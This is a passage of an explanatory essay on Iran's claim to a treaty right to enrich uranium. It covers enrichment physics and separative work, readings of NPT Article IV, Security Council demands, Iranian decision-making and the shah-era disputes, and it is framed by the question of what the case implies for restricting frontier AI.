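# Iran's claim to uranium enrichment as a national right, and what it implies for restricting frontier AI

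## What is uranium enrichment, and why does the same technology serve reactors and bombs?

Iran maintains that it has a right to enrich uranium on its own soil for peaceful purposes, and that no outside power may take this right away. Governments of rival factions have held this position since the early 2000s, presenting it as a matter of national dignity and denying that they want a nuclear weapon. The United States, Israel and several European governments reply that the same plants could make uranium for a bomb. The dispute has continued through two decades of talks and sanctions, a major agreement in 2015, and two wars, the first in June 2025 and the second from February 2026. In AI, some researchers and officials want international limits on the most capable models, and a state facing such limits might respond much as Iran has, by insisting on having the technology while denying that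 it wants a weapon.

Enrichment means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium. Much of the dispute over enrichment follows from the physics of that process.

### Isotopes and centrifuges

Isotopes are forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits easily, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so too much of it stops the reaction. An ordinary power reactor can run on fuel with a small share of uranium-235 because the water around the fuel slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. A bomb relies on fast neutrons, so it needs a much higher concentration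 of uranium-235.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the practical way to separate them is by their slight difference in mass. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, describes how a gas centrifuge does this. A rotor spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine achieves little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, passing the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the one before.

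Nothing in a centrifuge restricts it to reactor fuel. If the operators take the output and put it through again, the concentration goes on rising. These are the levels that matter:

- 0.7% is natural uranium.
- 3 to 5% is the usual fuel for power reactors. The 2015 nuclear deal held Iran to 3.67%.
- 20% is the line at which the International Atomic Energy Agency stops calling uranium low-enriched and starts calling it high-enriched. Some research reactors use material at about this level.
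- 60% is the highest level at which Iran is known to have produced uranium in quantity.
- About 90% is "weapons-grade".

The last label is slightly misleading, because a nuclear explosive is possible with uranium enriched to well below 90%. Weapon designers prefer 90% or more because it keeps the bomb small. Holdren cites unclassified calculations for a simple design that yields 10 to 15 kilotons with 93% material and 2.5 to 4 kilotons with the same mass of 60% material. Getting the full yield at 60% would take about four times as much uranium, and the bomb would be too heavy for a missile.

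### Most of the work comes early

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% is much easier than enriching it from 0.7% to 5%. Katz (2023), in *The Uranium Enrichment Process*, illustrates this by counting atoms. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 7 in 140, or 5%. Removing another 105 gives 20%, and removing 23 more gives nearly 60%. After that, removing only 4 more leaves seven atoms of uranium-235 and one of uranium-238, which is close to 90%.

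Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 assigned a "value" to a mixture of isotopes according to how far it has been sorted. For a mixture in which the fraction x is uranium-235, the value per kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs towards either pure isotope. Separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in. With P kilograms of product, W of waste (the "tails") and F of feed,

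SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaving tails at 0.3%. All the uranium-235 ends up in either the product or the tails, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed, 217 kg of which becomes tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed's total from the other two gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. The rest of this table repeats the calculation with richer feed and the same tails.

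| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

A country that has made ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching that uranium for a bomb. According to Holdren, enriching uranium to 5% for reactor fuel takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%, the level he uses as the target for a bomb.

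Scale adds to the problem, because a power reactor needs tonnes of fuel each year and a bomb needs kilograms. By Holdren's figures, a large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU a year, enough to enrich uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant sized for a somewhat less demanding reactor. In a year, it could produce enough material for 20 bombs from natural uranium, or for 52 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3%. The second figure rises to 85 if the operators work faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

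Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges, all much weaker than modern commercial ones, with a total capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Holdren points out that this was too little to fuel Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, which needs about 150,000 SWU a year and gets its fuel from Russia. In theory, even 60,000 SWU was enough for about six bombs a year of the crudest type. Holdren thinks Iran most likely had several reasons for enriching: a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cut-off, and a start on fuelling future reactors.

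Iran also held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 SWU, which the plants could have done in roughly nine days before the strikes, at the lower estimate of their capacity. This estimate leaves out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, and nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges still run.

### Benefits, capability and weapon

Latent capability is the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Enriched uranium is the hardest part to get, though not the only one, and Holdren reports estimates of between a month and a year for turning the material into a bomb. Hedging means deliberately keeping a latent capability as insurance. Whether a government is hedging depends on its intentions, which are much harder for outsiders to establish than the number of centrifuges it has. Germany and the Netherlands,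 for example, both host commercial enrichment plants, but few people would say either is hedging.

A state that says it will not give up a technology may want the benefits, which here are electricity and medical isotopes; the capability, meaning its own centrifuges and the people who know how to build them; or the weapon. It can have the benefits without the capability, as at Bushehr, where Russia delivers the reactor fuel and takes it away after use. Iran insists on the capability as well. In June 2026, with a draft accord to end the war on the table, AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* quoted Iran's state news agency as saying that Tehran would seek a final agreement that let it both enrich uranium as a right and keep its enriched material. Iran denies seeking the weapon, though whether past weapons work undercuts that denial has long been disputed.

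In much of the diplomacy, one side has offered benefits while Iran has asked for capability. That capability is also uncomfortably close to a weapon in physical terms. A plant enriching uranium to 3.67% under inspection is politically a long way from a bomb, but about a third of the enrichment work remains. With a stockpile at 60%, almost none remains.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and Iran has been a party from the start. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* describes a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, all parties commit to pursuing disarmament, and all may develop nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The basis for the last part is Article IV, which refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear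 energy. Iran reads that right as covering enrichment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their commitments through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors verify that none has gone missing. In Iran the system has largely stopped working. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran suspended access to the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that this violates Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran blames the attacks for its tensions with the agency. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked to take an inventory as soon as possible.

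### Who decides in Iran

The Supreme Leader, a senior cleric who holds office for life, outranks the elected government. He directs foreign policy, commands the armed forces and, as Firstpost explains, alone can declare war or peace. Ali Khamenei held the post from 1989 until a US-Israeli airstrike killed him on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. It is unclear how much power Mojtaba has, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions.

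The president, Masoud Pezeshkian since 2024, heads the government. Parliament, led by its speaker Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, passes laws. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, can veto them, as RTÉ notes. Parliament has at times used its power to advance the nuclear programme, as in December 2020, when it passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20%.

These offices meet in the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates nuclear and defence policy. The president chairs it, and its secretary often speaks for it publicly. Mohsen Rezaei has been secretary since August 2026. In November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Rezaei had repeated that Iran would not transfer its uranium abroad under any deal with Washington. DW's account of the 2026 talks suggests how these offices work together. It cites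 a statement attributed to Mojtaba Khamenei, which said that he had "in principle" held a different view, but agreed to negotiations after Pezeshkian, as the council's chairman, assured him that he would safeguard the Iranian people's rights.

Iranian politicians fall into three rough camps, and people move between them. Reformists, such as Pezeshkian and Mohammad Khatami, president from 1997 to 2005, favour looser political and social controls and easier relations with the West. Pragmatists, such as Hassan Rouhani, president from 2013 to 2021, care most about the economy and the survival of the state, and will deal with adversaries to protect both. Conservatives put loyalty to the revolution and the Supreme Leader first and distrust Western offers. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, president from 2005 to 2013, came from their hard-line wing. Ali Larijani, the council secretary killed by an airstrike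 in March 2026, had spent most of his career among the conservatives, but RFE/RL calls him a pragmatist.

### Timeline

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help, long before the dispute. The United States supplied the first reactor in 1967, according to PBS's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026).

- **1957.** Iran, under the shah, signs a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.
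- **1979.** The Islamic Revolution overthrows the shah. The new leaders shelve most nuclear projects, then revive the programme in the late 1980s.
- **August 2002.** An exiled opposition group reveals an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz.
- **October 2003.** Iran agrees with France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the EU-3) to suspend enrichment while they negotiate.
- **2006.** Iran announces in April that it has enriched uranium to 3.5%. The UN Security Council demands a halt in July and imposes sanctions in December.
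- **July 2015.** After an interim agreement in 2013, Iran and six powers conclude the nuclear deal, which limits enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.
- **May 2018.** President Trump withdraws the United States from the deal. Iran later exceeds its limits and from 2021 enriches to 60%.
- **June 2025.** Israel and then the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites. In September UN sanctions return.
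- **February to June 2026.** The United States and Israel attack Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire follows in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum. US officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) said the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and waived sanctions without ending them for good.
- **December 2026.** The two sides have missed the memorandum's August deadline for a final agreement. On 5 December, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi says talks can resume if Washington is serious. A day later Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports Iran's mission in Vienna as saying that no binding international instrument sets a 3% ceiling on enrichment.

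## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty give states a right to enrich?

The NPT does not mention enrichment. Iran bases its claim on the first paragraph of Article IV, under which nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right of all the Parties" to pursue "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". The sentence ends "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other parties to make or acquire them.

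Iran's argument has five steps:

1. The right is inalienable, so no other state can take it away.
2. It covers research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
3. Enriching uranium is part of production.
4. Iran's purpose is peaceful.
5. Therefore nobody may forbid Iran to enrich.

When the United States demanded in May 2025 that Iran end all enrichment, Araghchi replied that Iran had "every right to possess the full nuclear fuel cycle as a founding signatory", according to Iran International's *Demanding end to enrichment erodes chances of a deal, Araghchi warns US*. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Iran did sign the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in February 1970 (Pandey, 2026).

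### Does "production" include enrichment?

Article III makes it hard to sustain a strict reader's objection to the third step, which is that Article IV refers to the production of nuclear energy, while a centrifuge plant produces fuel. Article III lets states export equipment for the "production of special fissionable material" to countries without nuclear weapons, for peaceful purposes, as long as safeguards apply. The IAEA's statute defines that material to include enriched uranium. The definition also includes plutonium, which reactors produce, so the passage is not conclusive. But it would be an odd provision if the drafters had meant to keep those countries from making fuel.

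The drafters also showed, with nuclear explosives, that they could ban a technology with peaceful uses. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to make any "nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose, and Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions instead. Brazil, which wanted to develop such explosives itself, called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, according to American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The treaty contains no comparable arrangement for enrichment.

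The treaty's negotiating record contains evidence for both answers. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, reviews it in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026). Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel-cycle technology and obliged other countries to supply nuclear fuel. The conference adopted none of them, and Goodman concludes that it left Article IV vague on purpose. But American negotiators told other delegations that the treaty did not prohibit enriching or stockpiling uranium under safeguards. Goodman treats these statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiating committee and wrote the text together.

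The Johnson administration gave the Senate the same account in 1968. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that neither enrichment nor stockpiling for a peaceful programme would violate Article II if safeguards applied. He thought evidence that an activity was meant to acquire an explosive would point to a violation. An internal history of the talks released by the US State Department records an earlier exchange on the wording of the safeguards article. Soviet diplomats wanted it to refer to "activities", because inspections covered facilities too. Foster answered that it was the materials that could make bombs. The final text uses both "material" and "activities", and it subjects material to inspection wherever a state uses it without forbidding any particular kind of plant.

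Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni, two American non-proliferation specialists, argue by contrast in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* that the negotiators never reached a consensus that states without weapons had a "right" to make fuel. They also doubt the value of monitoring, because it could reveal a diversion too late to prevent a bomb.

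Much of this disagreement comes from the word "right". Legal theorists distinguish a liberty, which means a state does no wrong by acting, from a claim, which means somebody else owes it something. The negotiating record supports a liberty to enrich under safeguards, but gives little support to a claim on anyone's help. Article IV's second paragraph does commit parties to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but the Arms Control Association points out that "facilitate" is a weak verb and that nobody has settled what is "possible". The association describes the first paragraph as a savings clause, which preserves a right the parties already had. Goodman agrees, arguing that the right comes from sovereignty and that the treaty neither grants nor enlarges it.

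Some scholars read the treaty more favorably to Iran. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, has argued in books on the treaty that Western governments inflate its non-proliferation duties and neglect its guarantee of peaceful use. His criticism has some force against the view that the treaty prohibits enrichment because it doesn't mention it. It gives weaker support to the claim that other states must tolerate every enrichment plant, whatever its owner's record.

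### The American position since 1968

The United States has grown steadily less willing to call enrichment a right, though it has rarely said outright that the treaty forbids it. In February 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would oppose selling enrichment equipment to any state without a full-scale, working plant. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues that this policy is lawful because Article IV leaves suppliers free to choose what they sell. Bush also proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment. Goodman reports that some governments suspected a scheme to deprive them of the technology.

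In a statement to one of the review conferences that parties to the treaty hold every five years, the United States complained of "spurious claims" that other states were wrongfully blocking legitimate programmes (the text is in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*). Barack Obama's administration sounded friendlier but did not settle what Article IV means. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told Iran on television in July 2009 that it had a right to civil nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* criticises her answer for sidestepping that question. At the 2010 review conference, the United States joined a consensus document that called on parties to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies. In 2013 Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator with Iran, told the Senate that Article IV did not mention enrichment.

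The US position hardened again in 2026. In his opening remarks to that year's review conference, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, credited the treaty with enabling cooperation on peaceful uses (Yeaw 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). A commentary on Energy Central reports that he also told the delegates there was no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium. This can be consistent with Foster's testimony, since a treaty may permit something without guaranteeing it. The commentary goes further than Yeaw and calls on governments to read the treaty from now on as forbidding states without nuclear weapons to make nuclear fuel. That reading would contradict what the Senate heard in 1968.

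The conference ended on 22 May without agreement. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) appears to attribute the failure to references to Iran's programme that the United States insisted on including. In October Iran's envoy told the UN General Assembly that no state could rewrite the treaty to undermine Tehran's right, according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran's right to nuclear energy* (2026). This is procedurally correct, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it.

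### What breaking the rules does to the right

The fourth step, that Iran's purpose is peaceful, matters more to the argument than its length suggests. In a statement that Dawn quotes, the Iranian diplomat Kazem Gharibabadi says the legal criterion for this is that no material or activity has gone to military purposes.

Iran's critics answer that a state can lose the presumption that its nuclear work is peaceful before anyone catches it diverting uranium. Goodman describes this presumption as covering work under safeguards, and says it no longer holds once a state conceals part of that work. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States concluded that the hidden programme was for weapons, which would breach Article II itself. Iran denies this.

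The treaty's wording poses a problem for the critics. Article IV makes the right conditional on compliance with Articles I and II, but doesn't mention Article III, which covers safeguards. A government could therefore admit to poor nuclear record-keeping and still maintain that it had met the condition. The parties, including Iran, largely closed this gap in 1995, when the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely adopted a document tying the right to Article III as well.

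Even so, the treaty has no clause that takes the right away from a state for breaking its safeguards agreement, or that sets out how the state could regain it. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, calls the right explicitly conditional and accuses Iran of reading only part of the sentence. That seems correct, but it leaves open who decides that a state has failed the condition and how long the state then loses the right.

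"Inalienable" also does not mean that a state must use the right. A government can promise not to enrich, temporarily or permanently, and still keep the right in principle. Iran did something similar when it suspended enrichment in 2003, which it called voluntary, and when it accepted limits on the level and scale of its enrichment in 2015. Iran can therefore cite the word to argue against being forced to stop enriching, but not to justify refusing a deal.

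### Can the Security Council order a halt?

In July 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, including research (Resolution 1696). In December, it repeated the demand and added sanctions (Resolution 1737). It passed four more resolutions by 2010. INSS argues that these resolutions "trump" any privilege under the NPT.

Iran's duty to obey a Security Council order to stop enriching comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. People usually cite Article 103 instead, which gives duties under the Charter precedence over duties under any other treaty. But the NPT does not oblige Iran to enrich, so stopping would create no conflict between duties for Article 103 to resolve. Article 103 matters more for Iran's suppliers, because a Council ban on a sale overrides their promise to facilitate nuclear trade.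 Article IV of the NPT gives Iran little protection against the Council, because it provides only that nothing "in this Treaty" affects the right, and the Council's authority comes from the Charter.

The International Court of Justice faced a comparable problem in 1992. Two men were accused of bombing an airliner, and Libya asked the court to protect a right, under a treaty on aircraft sabotage, to prosecute them at home. Before the court ruled, the UN Security Council ordered Libya to surrender them, and the court declined to grant interim protection.

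Iran calls the resolutions unlawful. It argues that the Council may use its coercive powers only against a threat to peace, that Iran's programme was never one, and that the Council exceeded its authority by overriding a treaty right. The resolutions never expressly find that Iran threatened the peace. However, they invoke the chapter of the Charter that contains the Council's binding powers, and most governments treated them as binding. So did Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, who urged Iran to comply fully with them after it vowed to go on enriching uranium to 20%, as UN News reported in *UN chief urges Iran to desist from vow to enrich more uranium*.

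The resolutions give weaker support to a permanent ban. The Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment to build confidence and allow negotiations, and in the preambles it recalled the treaty parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy. A government that wants Iran to give up enrichment permanently needs Iran's consent or a new Council decision.

Governments disagree about whether the old demands bind Iran today. The Council lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025 the EU-3 restored them through snapback, the deal's procedure for bringing back UN sanctions without a vote open to veto. Western governments regard the six resolutions as in force, but Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid. In October 2026 Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, dismissed an American call for Iran to abandon its nuclear programme and said that Tehran had an "inalienable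 right" to pursue it, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon 'inalienable right'* (2026).

### The complaint of unequal treatment

The right in Article IV applies "without discrimination", and Iranian officials often ask why other states may enrich uranium when Iran may not. According to Iran International, Araghchi told the Americans in 2025 that several Asian, European and South American members of the NPT enriched uranium while rejecting nuclear weapons.

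The comparison with Japan helps Iran least. Japan has enriched uranium at Rokkasho since 1992 and holds tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel in earlier years, so it has a considerable latent weapons capability. But it also has dozens of power reactors that need fuel, and it accepts the IAEA's more intrusive inspections under the Additional Protocol.

Brazil is a harder case for Iran's critics. Its navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme that the government revealed in 1987. Brazil now enriches uranium at Resende, has declined to sign an Additional Protocol, and in 2004 refused to let inspectors see its centrifuges in full until the two sides reached a compromise. It is also working on a nuclear-powered submarine. The legal difference is that Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998, after disclosing the programme, whereas Iran was already a party when it built its secret plant.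 Another difference is that Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

South Korea's case is a closer test of how the IAEA treats a breach. In 2004 the South Korean government admitted that scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. A milder response was defensible because the amounts were tiny and the government cooperated. An Iranian could still object that South Korea was an American ally, and that in November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment.

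The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, promised the United States in a 2009 agreement that it would not enrich or reprocess, and it now runs four reactors on imported fuel. American officials hold this up as a model. It shows that a state can have nuclear power without centrifuges, but the Emirates had not built any when they made the promise. They also obtained a clause that lets them ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another country in the region better terms.

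That clause makes Saudi Arabia important, because the kingdom has long resisted making the Emirati promise. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments said they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, and their announcement contained no Saudi pledge to forgo enrichment. An agreement that did not rule out Saudi enrichment would strengthen Iran's complaint and give the Emirates grounds to revisit their own terms.

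Suppliers generally reply that they judge conduct, and that Iran's has been worse. This explains much of the difference between Iran and Japan, but not Bush's 2004 rule, which separated countries by whether they already had a working plant. The political scientist Scott Sagan suggests another way to justify limits on fuel-making. Article VI obliges every party to pursue disarmament, including states without weapons, so he would treat international control of the fuel cycle as part of those states' contribution. The proposal would be more persuasive if the nuclear powers were disarming, but most of them are modernising their arsenals, as *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Grenada Chronicle, points out.

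### The argument over "three point something percent"

On 1 December 2026 António Guterres, in his last month as UN Secretary-General, told a forum that the NPT allowed countries to enrich uranium to about 3% for civilian use, and that Iran should be able to do so if others could verify it (RIA Novosti, *Генсек ООН заявил, что Иран должен сохранить право на обогащение урана*, 2026). Four days later, in Doha, he proposed a settlement in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and Washington would accept Iranian enrichment at the level he attributed to the treaty. The Grenada Chronicle gives his figure as "three point something percent", while The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* quotes him as saying 3.75%.

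Iran's mission in Vienna contradicted him the next day. It wrote that there were no limits on enrichment for peaceful purposes, and gave as examples enrichment to 20% for medical and industrial isotopes and to more than 20% for ship propulsion.

Iran is right about the treaty's text, which contains no percentage. Guterres did not explain his figure, but analysts suspect he meant the 3.67% cap in the 2015 deal, which applied only to Iran.

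Although the man Iran corrected was defending its enrichment against American pressure, his version would have seriously weakened Iran's bargaining position. Iran accepted the 2015 cap as a temporary concession in exchange for sanctions relief, in a deal whose text denied that it set a precedent. If the treaty already limited every state to about that level, Iran had given up nothing by accepting the cap and could not offer it as a concession in the next negotiation.

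A ceiling would also make years of Iranian enrichment a violation. In June 2025, days before Israel's attack, Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted in a published note that enrichment to 60% "is not banned by the NPT" and that all of it was declared and verifiable (Iran International, *Tehran releases explanatory note defending 60% enrichment*, 2025). Iran still wants to keep the uranium it enriched to that level.

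The mission's examples are not equally strong. Iran has a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes and runs on fuel enriched to about 20%, but it has no nuclear-powered ships. Naval fuel is sensitive because a standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection while using it in a submarine reactor, and because American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. A state could therefore cite a permitted purpose for uranium enriched to any level.

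The rule Guterres mistakenly described would have been easy to check, since inspectors can measure enrichment levels. Under the actual treaty, the lawfulness of uranium enriched to 60% depends on whether it is under safeguards and what Iran intends to do with it.

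## How did enrichment become a national cause that rival governments shared?

Iranian officials claimed fuel-cycle rights under the NPT before the Islamic Republic existed. The shah's government pressed this claim with two American administrations in the 1970s, mostly about plutonium and mostly in private. The claim became a public cause only after August 2002, when the exposure of the Natanz plant forced the government to explain a programme it had hidden. By 2006 no leading politician would openly oppose the return to enrichment.

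### The shah's dispute with Washington

In 1973 the shah asked Akbar Etemad, a nuclear physicist, to draw up a plan for a nuclear industry. Milani (2010), in *The Shah's Atomic Dreams*, describes how the shah read Etemad's 13-page draft and told the prime minister to fund it, without debate in parliament. The plan called for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity. By 1976 Etemad's Atomic Energy Organization had a budget of $1.3 billion.

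The United States wanted to sell reactors to Iran but worried about reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium, like highly enriched uranium, can be used to make a bomb, and in May 1974 India had exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Washington therefore asked for a veto over the reprocessing of any fuel it supplied. In April 1975 American officials described the problem this created in the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group*. They were asking Iran to accept tighter controls on plutonium than they had required in earlier agreements, including those with countries outside the NPT. Iran wanted a complete fuel cycle, "including an enrichment capability", and believed that as a party to the treaty it should not have to give that up. The officials also conceded that the United States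 had promised parties better treatment than non-parties.

The National Security Archive (2009) has collected the cables that followed. In November 1975 the shah told an interviewer that the American terms conflicted with Iran's sovereignty, and that the French and Germans would never dream of asking for such things. In July 1976 Etemad rejected the veto in a paper that claimed for Iran the "full right to decide" what to do with its spent fuel. American embassy officials called the paper extreme. In February 1977 Etemad told a press conference that no country had a right to dictate nuclear policy to another.

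At the same press conference, however, Etemad announced that Iran had given up on a national reprocessing plant. The agreement the two governments initialled in 1978 kept the American veto, so Iran could not reprocess American-supplied fuel or enrich American-supplied uranium unless both sides agreed. In return, according to a memorandum declassified by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Iran was promised equal treatment. If Washington later let another country reprocess under comparable conditions, Iran could have its own American-supplied fuel reprocessed in Britain or France. The Emirates secured similar protection in 2009. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The history of Iran's nuclear energy program* (2009), the shah and his advisers apparently accepted the restrictions for the sake of the reactors and good relations with Washington. The two governments had not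 yet signed the agreement when the revolution came.

The shah's government claimed a right in principle and then bargained over its use. It could bargain quite easily because it had never tried to make the public care about the issue. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Byrne and Burr, 2015) lists other arguments that the shah's government and the Islamic Republic shared, including that Iran's oil would eventually decline.

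Iranian politicians have drawn a different lesson from the period. In 2006 Ahmadinejad told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that European countries had been willing to give the shah nuclear technology and had turned against it only under the Islamic Republic. Milani cites the American documents to rebut this, and he is right about Washington and reprocessing. Other parts of the complaint are better supported. Chubin (2010) points out in *The Politics of Iran's Nuclear Program* that Washington approved building a reactor at Bushehr under the shah and opposed it afterwards. Britain went further than the Americans in the 1970s. Wintour (2026) reports in *'Deeply ideological'* that it considered a joint nuclear company with Iran and recognised that this would mean helping Iran to master enrichment.

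### The cancelled contracts

The revolutionaries of 1979 did not want the nuclear programme. According to Vaez and Sadjadpour in *Iran Nuke Odyssey 2*, they thought it a costly Western imposition on a country rich in oil. A gas-fired power station would cost about $300 per kilowatt, against $2,500 to $3,000 at Bushehr. They also worried about earthquakes and the recent accident at Three Mile Island. Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, said the unfinished buildings at Bushehr could serve as wheat silos. Construction stopped in July, and the provisional government abandoned the contracts. In *Atoms for Peace*, Sahimi (2013) recalls visiting the Atomic Energy Organization's headquarters that June to ask about the scholarship it had awarded him to study in America. Officials told him they had cancelled it, before he had received any money.

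Western governments and companies then withheld things that Iran had already paid for. After the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the city's research reactor, which shut down for a time. The German company Kraftwerk Union ended its contract at Bushehr, where Iran had already spent about $2.8 billion. In 1982 Iran won a ruling that German firms must deliver about 80,000 pieces of equipment, but it got no compensation for the unfinished reactors or the fuel. Iran had also bought a 10% share in Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium. In a 1991 settlement, it recovered $1.6 billion from a loan to that project but got no right to the enriched uranium.

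Iran had already restarted the programme during its war with Iraq, and it kept losing suppliers. Under American pressure, China dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, which would have turned mined uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Russia, which had agreed to finish Bushehr, backed out of building a centrifuge plant.

Iran set out these grievances in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran complained that since the early 1980s others had broken valid contracts, withheld nuclear material that it owned, and obstructed its rights as a shareholder in foreign nuclear companies. Javad Zarif, then an ambassador, gave nearly the same list in an *Op-Ed in the New York Times*.

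Much of the list is accurate, but it begins in the early 1980s, which conveniently leaves out July 1979, when Iran itself halted construction, and the embassy seizure that November. The power-station contracts are therefore its weakest item. The items on research-reactor fuel and Eurodif uranium are stronger, and they matter more here because they concern fuel supply. Even if the United States had good reason to cut off a government that was holding its diplomats hostage, the episode showed that a supplier might stop deliveries during a political quarrel. Sina Azodi, a historian of the programme, told the Stimson Center that Iranians concluded from such experiences that they would have to make fuel themselves. Some foreign suppliers did sell to Iran, though, including Argentina, which delivered new fuel for the Tehran reactor in 1993.

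### From obscurity to a national project

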